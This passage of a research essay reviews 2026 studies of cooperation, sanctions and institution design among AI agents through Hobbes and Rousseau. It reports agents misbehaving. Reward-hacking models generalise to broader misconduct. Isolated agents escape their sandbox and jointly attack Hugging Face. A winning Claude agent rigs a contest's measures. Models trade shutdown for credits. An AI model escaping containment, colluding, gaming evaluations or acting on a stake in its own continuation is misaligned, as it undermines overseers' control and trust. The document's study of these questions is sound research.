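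The reward for cheating was the same in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the wider misconduct. A plausible explanation is that in human writing, people who cheat tend to do other bad things. A model that learns to break a rule may learn to do those things too, but a model that has permission to cheat isn't breaking a rule. Of all the evidence from artificial agents, this comes closest to the idea that society creates the threat it guards against, because the social meaning of cheating seems to have led to the other misconduct.

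Permission is an imperfect remedy because it leaves the cheating in place. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies for this kind of spreading misconduct can hide it, so that it reappears only in certain contexts.

### Cooperating to do harm

Agents can also do harm by cooperating, as chimpanzees do when they raid their neighbours. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that had jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed mainly to want to learn how their own test was scored. This motive doesn't explain why they helped one another. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue that the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether such agents valued one another's success or cooperated only because it served their own goals. The difference matters because agents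 that cooperate only for their own goals should stop once their interests diverge.

Perrault and Wilder tried to separate these motives in a simulated world where models earn credits, pay 10 credits a round to keep running, and shut down for good if their balance falls below zero. They offered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the option to shut down and give another instance 10,000 extra credits. It usually accepted when they called the other instance its "continuation" and almost never when they called it a "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. Claude Fable 5.1 was willing to shut down for nearly any partner, but less so for one that spent its spare credits on video games.

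A motive that depends on a single word is hard to attribute to either training or the prompt. Training presumably gave GPT-5.6 Sol some attachment to whatever counts as itself, and the prompt determined what that was. Perrault and Wilder expect future models to have steadier dispositions, because developers who want agents to work on their own for long periods have good reason to build them that way.

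## Which institutions make AI agents cooperate

Researchers can test whether an agent needs an artificial social order to cooperate, even when they can't tell where its motives came from. If agents with the same instructions defect without an institution and cooperate with one, they needed that institution or something like it.

### Contracts, mediators, reputation and repetition

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four mechanisms that could lead even selfish players to cooperate. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told every agent to maximise its own points. The agents played four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 points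 and the other got 0.

Each mechanism changes a round of this game in a different way:

- **Repetition.** After each round, the same two agents play again with a probability of 80 per cent, and they can see their last three rounds. By the earlier formula for permanent retaliation, cooperation can last if this probability is at least (3 − 2) / (3 − 1), or one half.
- **Reputation.** Each agent meets a new partner every round and sees what that partner did recently. In a fuller version, it also sees how the partner's own partners had behaved, which helps to distinguish a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat.
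- **Mediation.** An agent can let a mediator choose its move, and everyone knows the mediator's plan in advance. A good mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects if only one does. Delegating to it alongside the other agent earns 2 points, while holding out earns at most 1.
- **Contract.** The agents agree on payments that depend on their moves. Suppose anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay the victim 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point and the victim with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does.

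For mediation and contracts, each agent drafted a proposal, the agents voted, and the game's software carried out the winning proposal. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which better-scoring models became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
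|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7 | 2 |
| **Repetition** | 59 | 99 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32 | not measured |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 23 | not measured |
| **Mediation** | 70 | 100 |
| **Contract** | 80 | 100 |

Without a mechanism, nearly all the models defected, including those that didn't reason at length, so free-riding isn't limited to reasoning models. This is unsurprising, since the agents were told to maximise their own points.

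Among the simulated users studied by Willis and colleagues, selfishness often spread when users imitated success. Here, selection slightly reduced cooperation when there was no mechanism, but raised it from 59 to 99 under repetition. Competition between agents therefore doesn't have to favour the selfish ones, because the rules determine which conduct earns most.

Repetition is also the best evidence here against the claim that cooperation needs an artificial order, because the agents cooperated without a contract or anyone to enforce one. But repetition worked almost perfectly only after selection had removed the models that played badly. In a mixed population, enforceable agreements worked better.

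Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation among rational players. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the differences in the table largely reflect how well the models used each mechanism. The models used reputation badly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, so an agent had little reason to build a good reputation.

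Contracts produced the most cooperation but didn't divide its benefits evenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114 on the same scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 56, partly because it was sometimes too generous. Rousseau objected on similar grounds to the rich man's proposal for a common government, which ended the fighting on terms that suited the rich.

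### Paying to punish

Under a contract, the software collects the payment, but agents seem to do worse when they have to punish one another at their own expense. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), groups of four Qwen 2.5 models played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and every token put into the shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. In some games, agents could then spend 1 token to take 3 from another member. The table compares the models with people who played the same game. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

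| Average contribution in the last round | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| **0.5 billion** | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| **7 billion** | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| **14 billion** | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| **32 billion** | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Misdirected punishment explains part of the failure. The 14-billion-parameter model tended to punish the largest contributors, and did so from the first round, so retaliation for earlier rounds can't explain it. But the 32-billion-parameter model mostly punished low contributors, and contributions still didn't rise.

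The comparison exaggerates the difference between people and agents. People's contributions had collapsed without punishment, so punishment had much more room to raise them. Teo's program also counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded. The experiment gives good reason not to assume that a sanction that works on people will work on software, but the models it tested are small and old, so it doesn't establish that sanctions fail with current ones.

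### A town with one persistent offender

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied sanctions in a simulated town, where agents have many more choices than in a game. Ten agents, all run by Grok 4.20, could talk, work, vote and propose laws. They could also punch, intimidate or rob one another and set fire to buildings. The researchers chose Grok because a society of ten Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation of this kind, and all of its members had died within four days.

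One agent, Anchor, had instructions in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict" using "physical confrontations". The following results are totals for five runs of three simulated days each.

| | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| **No enforcement** | 152 | 39 |
| **Sanctions, with proof from witnesses** | 249 | 18 |
| **Sanctions, with proof from a signed record** | 251 | 9 |
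| **Software that refuses every crime** | 0 | 0 |

In Hobbes's terms, Anchor is a dominator and most of the others are moderates. When the researchers introduced sanctions, the moderates committed fewer crimes and Anchor committed more. Results varied a lot between runs, so some of this may be chance. The warning in the agents' prompts may also have restrained the moderates more than the sanctions themselves did, since victims had to walk to a police station to report a crime and few did.

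In another study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues let agents report crimes from anywhere. Agents then reported about a third of crimes. The signed record proved 92 per cent of those reports, compared with 42 per cent for witnesses. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

Hobbes could say that the penalty was too small. An act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a sanction took away 210. If victims report one act in three and every report leads to a sanction, the penalty must exceed 240 points for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. Witnesses could prove slightly less than half of reported intimidations, so if sanctions required their proof, the penalty would have to be nearly 500 points. A larger penalty might have deterred an agent that weighed gains against losses, but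 probably not Anchor, which had been told to create conflict and treated being reported as more of it.

Changing Anchor's profile would presumably have prevented most of the crime with very little effort, which supports Rousseau's view that it matters where a threat comes from. But when agents belong to different owners, the victims can't edit the offender's instructions and have to protect themselves another way.

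The software prevented crimes by refusing to carry them out, whatever the agents wanted. It blocked 37 attempts, 36 of them by Anchor. As in Long's simulation, the absence of crime doesn't show that any agent became more peaceful. The software could also block only the acts its designers had thought of. When the researchers allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching.

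Other experiments that Hyland-Wood and colleagues review also favour prevention. In a marketplace of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly sanctions or a court. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, reasoning models often avoided the group that allowed punishment, so the agents that most needed restraint could escape punishment.

### When the authority cheats

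Like Long's Sovereign, the software that policed this town couldn't cheat. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin removed this safeguard by dividing their ten agents among three organisations. In some runs, Anchor's organisation ran the whole platform, so it blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In others, all three kept copies of the record and checked one another's actions, and none could approve its own agents' actions or judge complaints against them.

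| Who checked the agents' actions | Crimes | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|
| **One honest organisation** | 0 | none made |
| **One dishonest organisation** | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| **Three honest organisations** | 0 | none made |
| **Three organisations, one of them dishonest** | 0 | 0 of 55 |

Hobbes is right that an honest central authority can keep the peace, and sharing the work among three organisations did not reduce crime further. But when the central authority was dishonest, it let its own agent commit all 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and had innocent agents punished. Agents from the other two organisations did little to resist. They filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although none had succeeded, and never proposed expelling an agent of the organisation that was cheating them.

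The three researchers helped to design the shared record, and they acknowledge that its success follows mainly from its rules. Its success also depends on at least some of the organisations being honest. If two had colluded, they could presumably have convicted the third's agents of crimes that never happened. Still, the comparison separates deliberate design from central control, which Hobbes combined. All four arrangements were deliberately designed, but only some were run by a single organisation.

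### Leaders who can only persuade

Rules for sharing something that can run out are harder to write than rules against punching. In 2024, researchers built GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource such as a fishery. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario ended in collapse. A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven et al., 2025), found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Reasoning may help because an agent that overfishes also destroys its own future catch.

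Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added leaders to GovSim. GovSim's lake holds up to 100 units of fish. After each round of fishing, the remaining stock doubles on average, so eight agents can each take 6.25 units from a full lake without depleting it. A leader writes a plan for the group and reports on the catch, but every agent still decides privately how much to take. In some groups, four candidates with different attitudes competed for election each round, while in others one leader stayed in charge throughout.

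The table gives results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents prompted to be truthful. The game lasted at most six rounds.

| Leadership | Total catch | Rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 118 | 1.9 |
| **Elected** | 179 | 4.5 |
| **Fixed, values its own and others' catch** | 221 | 5.8 |
| **Fixed, altruistic** | 182 | 5.2 |
| **Fixed, self-interested** | 165 | 3.2 |
| **Fixed, competitive** | 101 | 1.1 |

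Across models and settings, groups with elected leaders caught 55 per cent more than groups without leaders. They also did better on average than groups with fixed leaders, but that average includes leaders whom the researchers had told to be competitive. The best kind of fixed leader did better than the elected ones. Elections seem to help mainly by keeping bad leaders out, since competitive candidates often received no votes.

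Unlike the leaderless groups, the groups with elections included four candidates with assigned attitudes, some very restrained, so the improvement may not be due to elections alone. But this difference in members can't explain the success of a single fixed leader who valued others' catch. One agent's restraint couldn't have saved the lake if the other seven had kept fishing as before, so the leader's plan and arguments must have influenced them.

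These leaders could not punish anyone, yet the agents often kept to a plan, as Ostrom's human players did. Leaders helped larger groups more, as Hume would have expected. Without a leader, groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents emptied the lake in the first round every time, while groups with elected leaders survived for 5.6 rounds on average. But the agents also followed bad leaders, and groups with the competitive leader did worse than groups with no leader.

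### Agents that write binding laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery make laws. The agents fished for up to 12 rounds, and each needed 7 units of fish a round to survive. They proposed laws as short computer programs, which could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. If a majority approved a law, the software enforced it from then on.

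Rehm ran eight models five times under each set of conditions. The figures show how often a community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. A community that expelled a member could still count as a success.

| Supply of fish | No law-making | Law-making by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| **Plentiful** | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| **Just enough over the whole game** | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| **Eventually too little for five** | 0.0% | 2.5% |

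When fish were plentiful, the improvement was nine more communities out of forty. After correction for the number of comparisons in the study, a difference this size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). The results under scarcity are clearer, because communities nearly always failed with or without laws.

When fish were scarcest, the lake could eventually yield only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. The community could survive by expelling one member early, and agents often proposed this. But they passed only 1.6 per cent of the bills whose preview named the member who would be expelled. When Rehm asked agents to vote on different versions of one expulsion law, they approved it 8 per cent of the time if the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent if the expulsion would happen only in some later crisis.

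Rehm then tried three changes under the same severe scarcity. The success rate rose from 2.5 to 15 per cent when a single agent could pass laws without a vote, though the increase may be due to chance. Letting the agents reason at length raised it to 27.5 per cent, and every successful community had expelled someone. Starting with 100 units in a common treasury also raised it to 27.5 per cent, but ten of the eleven successful communities kept all five members. A treasury of that size could cover a shortage of 7 units a round for 14 rounds.

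Hobbes would have expected the single lawgiver to achieve more. The treasury fits Rousseau's view better, since he thought people could live in peace as long as there was enough food elsewhere. But agents could use the treasury only when they passed a law to share it, so they still had to agree on how to use the extra resources, and most communities still failed.

### Arrangements the agents invented

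In these experiments, researchers set up the procedure for making rules, but agents sometimes create rules without being asked. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a study in which populations of language-model agents formed shared conventions without a central authority and developed collective biases that no agent had on its own. A convention can be easy to maintain, like the rhythm of Hume's rowers, because nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it, but cooperation is harder when agents must divide something scarce.

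In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five agents worked on separate programming tasks while sharing one machine to test their code. Each had a deadline and a budget of credits. The agents bid for machine time, could negotiate in private, and then voted on the order of use. The researchers told them to base the order mainly on the bids, but some models also developed other arrangements, such as returning favours, protecting their reputations and taking turns. The table shows the percentage of negotiating rounds in which each behaviour appeared.

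| Model | Returning favours | Forming coalitions | Protecting a reputation | Making rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 19 | 14 | 30 | 19 |
| **Kimi K3** | 13 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| **GLM-5.3** | 18 | 27 | 6 | 5 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One agent gave up a better position to keep an earlier promise, explaining that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Keeping such promises depended on memory, as the theory of repeated games predicts. When GLM-5.3 could remember only the current round, it no longer returned favours or formed coalitions.

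Some of these arrangements, such as the favours the agents owed one another, grew out of their dealings. The agents created others deliberately. For example, one agent proposed settling ties by task number, and another later cited this as the established rule. The agents therefore built a small artificial order on their own, on top of the one their designers had given them.

Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether any of this improved results for the group. Agents sometimes formed coalitions that shut others out, and some friendly arrangements later turned into bidding wars. If only more advanced models can form coalitions, people who use cheaper ones may also end up at the back of the queue.

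An order that agents invent can also favour whoever designs it. In an Anthropic experiment described by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Claude agents in a turf war agreed to settle it with a performance contest. The losers stood down peacefully, but the winner had chosen measures that favoured itself. The outcome of such conflicts also depended strongly on the generation of Claude, so the experiment doesn't show that agents in general will resolve conflicts peacefully.

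### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

These comparisons would be hard to interpret if the agents weren't responding to their situation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to test whether they do. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ends up below 120, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*.

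If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. The group therefore does better by meeting the target only when *p* is above one half, and when *p* is zero, any contribution is wasted.

Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. Replacing the moral language in the prompt with neutral wording made little difference, but adding a statement that only the agent's own payoff mattered made a large one.

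| Average contribution when the risk is zero | Original prompt | Told that only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Ignorance doesn't fully explain this. When Huynh and colleagues asked in separate questions which strategy had the higher payoff, three of the models mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they still contributed the same amount. Teo's agents were similarly unresponsive, and nearly always kept contributing in a round they knew was the last.

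When agents in an experiment cooperate without an institution, they may therefore only be following a habit of giving an equal share. A sanction may also fail because the agents pay little attention to payoffs, rather than because it is badly designed. This doubt applies less to the *CoopEval* results, because the agents were told to maximise their own points and changed their behaviour a great deal when the rules changed. Software that refuses an action works regardless of how the agent responds.

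The models did respond to one another. For four of the five, differences between partners explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in their contributions in one set of games, while the level of risk explained very little. But cooperation based on fixed habits can be fragile when a different kind of agent joins the group. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed for nine rounds and then stopped. Cooperation in Michael Taylor's large groups was fragile in the same way.

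### The software in the background

Lasting cooperation among AI agents, too, doesn't always require an artificial order. Repeated dealings were enough for selfish agents once selection had removed those that played poorly. A follower of Hobbes can reply, as with Ostrom's villages, that a higher power was in the background. Someone designed the program in which each experiment ran, and agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma can't steal each other's points or shut each other down.

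This reply is stronger for software than it was for villages, because an agent can do only what its surroundings allow, and people usually build those surroundings. But the reply also makes the claim less informative. If any working computer system counts as an artificial order, then agents could never cooperate without one, and designers would still have to decide which further rules to add.

The evidence supports designed rules more clearly than central power. Enforceable contracts did better than repeated play in mixed groups, and three organisations that checked one another kept order as well as one honest host did. A single lawgiver brought no clear improvement, and how well a group with a fixed leader did depended on the leader's attitude. These results come from small groups and short games, and nobody has yet tested all these institutions on the same agents in the same world.

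Agents can also escape the rules their designers intended, as the OpenAI agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. According to Kumar and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated turned a shared store of software into a message board. They invented conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" for managing shared files, and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments. They cooperated well enough to break into the company's systems, though nobody had designed a social order for them.

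## Designing rules and motives together

Hobbes's sovereign has to govern people more or less as he finds them. He can punish theft, but he can't decide how much the next generation will want what others have. A company that trains AI agents has much more control over what its agents want. It can write rules for them, train them to care about one another's results, or do both, so the motives that Hobbes took as given become part of the design.

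Training is also an institution, since the developer rewards some conduct and penalises the rest. The scoring usually stops when the agent is deployed. Deployment is then a kind of removal test, because the agent operates without the rewards that shaped it.

### A traffic rule for robots

A designer can leave the agents' goals alone and restrict only their actions. In *Artificial Social Systems*, Moses and Tennenholtz proposed this for groups of robots or programs that share a space but serve different clients. The designer chooses a set of restrictions, called a social law, before the agents start work. Moses and Tennenholtz see this as a middle way between central control, which takes more resources and becomes fragile as a group grows, and complete independence, which leads to conflicts.

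Suppose that two corridors in a warehouse cross at a square with room for one robot. Moses and Tennenholtz point out that if a waiting robot may enter an intersection at any moment, no other robot can have a plan that guarantees a safe crossing. The designer could give the robots a shared clock and a law that repeats every four steps:

1. The first robot in the northbound queue may enter the square.
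2. It must leave.
3. The first robot in the eastbound queue may enter.
4. It must leave.

As long as the exits are clear, no two robots meet in the square. The robot at the front of a queue waits at most 3 steps, and the fifth in line waits at most 19. The robots don't need a controller or any information about where the others are going.

Simpler laws fail. If robots may enter whenever the square is empty, two can enter at once, and if each must give way to the other, both may wait forever. A ban on entering is safe, but it stops every robot from crossing. A law must restrict agents enough to protect the others' plans but leave each agent able to reach any acceptable goal, which Moses and Tennenholtz call the golden mean problem. They prove that finding such a law is NP-complete in their basic model, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case. Checking a proposed law and the plans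 that go with it is much easier, so a designer can use trial and error before the robots start.

The guarantee holds only if every robot obeys. Moses and Tennenholtz make manufacturers responsible for building robots that follow the law. Their approach doesn't change a robot's goals, but it still depends on control over how people build them.

### Making honesty pay

Mechanism design works without that control. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes it as game theory in reverse. The designer picks an outcome, then looks for a game in which self-interested agents with private information will produce it.

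If two robots reach the crossing together, the designer may want the more urgent one to go first. Asking them is useless, because both can claim to be urgent. The designer can instead hold an auction in which the higher bidder goes first and pays the amount of the lower bid. Suppose going first is worth 7 points to one robot. If the other bids 5, an honest bid of 7 wins and leaves a gain of 2, and a higher bid wouldn't change the price. If the other bids 9, the robot could win only by paying 9 for something worth 7. An honest bid is its best choice either way, so the designer doesn't need to know its character.

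This is the main attraction of mechanism design, and it suits Hobbes's view that rules should work even on selfish people. But Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, no voluntary mechanism can in general make honesty the best strategy for both and complete every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

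### What a contract cannot see

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need cooperative motives as well as rules, because no contract can cover everything that matters. In the paper's example, two firms' agents build software together. A contract can penalise an agent that contributes nothing, but if nobody can measure effort, it can't penalise one that works carelessly.

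To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that careful work costs an agent 3 points more than careless work and produces 4 more points of benefit, which the two agents share equally. The agent gets back only 2 of its 3 points, so a selfish agent works carelessly, although care would leave the pair 1 point better off. Huang and colleagues define a prosocial agent as one that maximises

own payoff + λ × total payoff of the group

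Here working carefully reduces the agent's own points by 1 and raises the total by 1, so the agent works carefully if λ is at least 1. At λ = 1, it values the other agent's points half as much as its own.

Huang and colleagues prove that when agents are selfish, any contract that can't distinguish the relevant situations leaves some loss. The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because it assumes that in some of these situations no available contract makes the best outcome an equilibrium. The conditions they identify for this assumption to hold are more useful. It holds, for example, when defection leaves the same evidence as cooperation, or when the temptation to defect exceeds the largest possible fine. The result doesn't apply when evidence is perfect and fines are unlimited.

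They also tested five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in prisoner's dilemmas with hidden effort. The table shows the percentage of games in which a pair reached the best joint outcome.

| | Told to maximise own payoff | No instruction about motives | Told to maximise the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| **Unenforced agreement** | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
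| **Contract enforced by software** | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Under an enforced contract, selfish agents took the cooperative action 82 per cent of the time, but often with low effort. The results in the last column are largely unsurprising, since these agents could see the payoffs and were told to maximise the total. In the middle column, models given no instruction about motives behaved almost as selfishly without an agreement as those told to be selfish, yet they kept agreements that nobody would enforce, which Hobbes would not have expected. But a sample prompt includes an instruction to honour the commitment, so the agents may have been obeying the experimenters as much as keeping a promise.

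Cooperative motives can also guide people in situations that no rule-maker foresaw. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* gives the example of a city planner who raises concerns about flooding without being asked. It would be hard to write a contract that required every such helpful act.

However, groups with good motives can still make bad decisions. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports that altruistic groups of language-model agents in simulated fisheries sometimes caught too little and starved, even when fish grew back quickly.

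### Norms and rules that develop together

In *Engineering Social Order* (2000), the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued that computer scientists relied too heavily on rigid rules and security devices. He wanted designers to also use decentralised social control, in which agents watch and correct one another. Under this approach, the designer sets up conditions in which norms can develop and revises the formal rules in response.

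The best argument for designing rules and motives together is that agents adapt to whatever rules they face. According to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), incentives lose their effect as participants adjust, so institutions must change or stop working. Developers could train a marketplace's rules for bidding and reputation alongside the agents that use them. The lake experiments by Huang and colleagues illustrate the harm from rules that don't change. Agents often wrote binding catch limits that were much too strict, and when a limit was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12 per cent of rounds. With predictable fish growth, groups with enforced contracts caught less than groups with no contract at all.

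*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) derives seven principles from research on human institutions. For example, agents that benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it, and people should be able to challenge those in authority. Törnberg applies the principles to MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents. The people or organisations that run the agents earn credits when their agents review papers, and spend them to submit papers. Agents might respond by writing superficial reviews or praising one another's work, so Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews and treating every rule as an experiment. Researchers could give matched populations of the same models different rules and compare the results. Törnberg runs the journal and offers it as an illustration, so it isn't yet evidence that the principles work.

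*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's claim that every lasting society must perform four functions: secure resources, pursue collective goals, settle conflicts among its members and pass on its values. Dividing each function into the same four gives sixteen types of institution, and dividing again gives 64 items to check. Ruan applied this checklist to OpenClaw, a system in which people run their own agents across the internet, and found at most 19 per cent of the items in place. Most of these were technical infrastructure, and almost nothing maintained shared values.

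A checklist can show that a court is missing without showing whether one would help. Parsons's theory also assumes that societies tend to hold together, and Ruan concedes that hostile agents would try to bypass institutions rather than join them. The proposal therefore includes economic penalties and technical enforcement, which brings it closer to mechanism design than its emphasis on values suggests. Ruan's argument for acting early is more persuasive, since rules are easier to introduce before agents and their owners have formed other habits.

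### A closed group with one developer

When a single developer trains every agent in a group, cooperative motives may be enough to deal with greed. The developer can test the agents before use and replace any that behave badly, and there are no outside agents that could exploit the cooperative ones. Contracts and fines would mostly add overhead. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, they brought almost no benefit once agents aimed at the group's total.

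Even these agents need a few rules. Two benevolent robots can block a crossing if each waits for the other to go first. A rule about who goes first only has to coordinate them, and the developer doesn't need a penalty to enforce it. Moses and Tennenholtz's approach works well here because the rule-maker also controls the manufacturing. The developer could instead let the robots form a convention during trial runs and keep it if it works.

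Much depends on whether the motives are stable, and Perrault and Wilder doubt that current models' motives are. A group that cooperates in a warehouse might not cooperate in an auction. The group also has to stay closed, which the developer can't assume it will, since agents that were supposed to be isolated attacked Hugging Face.

### An open network

No developer can choose everyone's motives on a network that anyone can join. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* accepts that prosocial prompts or training can help, but only when companies and users choose to use them. Some will have reasons not to. According to Ruan, attackers uploaded 1,184 malicious add-ons for OpenClaw agents in one campaign.

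A social law like Moses and Tennenholtz's fails here too, unless the platform can refuse forbidden actions. Mechanism design is more promising because it doesn't depend on an agent's character, but a fine can't be collected from an agent that disappears. The platform could require a deposit instead. Like Hobbes's punishments, the deposit would have to be larger if more offences went undetected. Honest newcomers would also have to pay it before they could trade, so making the network safer may make it harder to enter.

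Reputation works less well among agents than it does in a village. Törnberg notes that people can copy agents, replace them or run them under new identities, which weakens both reputations and sanctions, and concludes that responsibility should rest with an identifiable person or organisation. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, show that ordinary contracts also don't settle who owes the work and who gets paid when an agent's skill is copied. They simulated three sets of rules, under which a copy was a new independent supplier, a temporary worker under licence, or a successor that shared the original's duties. The agents did exactly the same work in all three cases, but the rules changed who owed it and who was paid. Every task succeeded, so the simulation didn't test who would bear the loss if a copy failed.

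Norms may still develop on such a network, but they take hold less easily when members come and go. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count an open network as a society until its members share some rules and a way to settle disputes. It also warns that overly strict rules could prevent agents from developing anything of their own, which is the golden mean problem again. An open network probably needs a small set of enforced rules first, with room for customs to grow around them.

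### One exploiter among cooperators

Suppose five agents each have 20 points and can put them into a pot that is doubled and split equally among all five. If all contribute, each ends up with 40 points. If one keeps its points, the four contributors get 32 each and the exploiter ends up with 52. The contributors are still better off than if nobody had contributed, so they could tolerate one exploiter. But users may see its 52 points and copy it. Willis and colleagues found that results collapsed as the share of selfish agents in a group grew, though they left open whether training models to cooperate would prevent this.

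A single defector can empty a fishery. Five agents fishing a lake of 100 tons can take 10 tons each every month if the remaining fish double. If four do this and the fifth takes the other 60 tons, the lake is empty after a month. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that agents might inspect one another's code before cooperating. The inspecting agent would then have to recognise a cooperative motive in the code, which is far harder when the motive is in a trained model than when it is written as an instruction in a prompt.

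Some exploiters copy the agents around them. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a Qwen model that always defected among other Qwen agents cooperated 99.5 per cent of the time in a group with four Claude agents. It saw only anonymous labels, so it must have been responding to the others' behaviour. In mixed groups without a manager that contained both Qwen and Grok, another frequent defector, both drifted towards contributing nothing by the twentieth round. A cooperative majority can therefore lead such an agent to cooperate, but there is no reason to think it would do the same for one like Anchor, which had instructions to cause trouble.

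Agents can protect themselves from a determined exploiter by excluding it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation rose from 19 to 85 per cent when agents tracked reputations and could cut their links with defectors. A developer could train agents to do this, but exclusion wouldn't save the lake if the exploiter could keep fishing. The group would also need a rule limiting access to the lake and someone able to enforce it.

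### What a designer should measure

A designer can test whether agents cooperate from their own motives, and not only because of the rules, by measuring how they treat strangers, what they do after a rule ends, and whether enforcement makes them less willing to cooperate voluntarily.

Researchers have already measured how AI agents treat strangers. Huang and colleagues had five models play single games with no agreement, and estimated that λ was at or near zero for four of them and clearly above zero only for the older GPT-4o. *SODE* (2026) describes a test with repeated games, in which five agents meet in pairs for ten rounds at a time, never learn who their partners are, and can't connect a partner with earlier meetings. The experimenters record the round in which each agent first defects.

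Kindness to a stranger may still be calculated. Perrault and Wilder suggest testing for this by varying whether the partner will find out what the agent chose. An agent that helps only when the partner will know is probably hoping for something in return. If it helps equally in both cases, that explanation becomes less likely.

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) reports an older experiment on removing a rule, in which a planning agent encouraged other learning programs to cooperate. In certain games, the programs kept cooperating after the experimenters switched the planning agent off. This is expected in a stag hunt, where each player does best by cooperating if the others do, so it doesn't show that the programs had acquired a taste for cooperation. The programs were also simpler than language models, which might behave differently.

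The comparisons of contracts and sanctions don't measure whether enforcement crowds out voluntary cooperation in language-model agents, because they used separate groups with and without a rule, not groups that lost one. Huang and colleagues came closer when they gave Grok agents the same contract and told only some of them that it would be enforced. In the one-off games, agents broke the contract 4 per cent of the time when they expected enforcement and 27 per cent when they didn't. In the fishery, the figures were 51 and 85 per cent. Expecting enforcement improved compliance, but these agents had never played under the rule and then had it removed.

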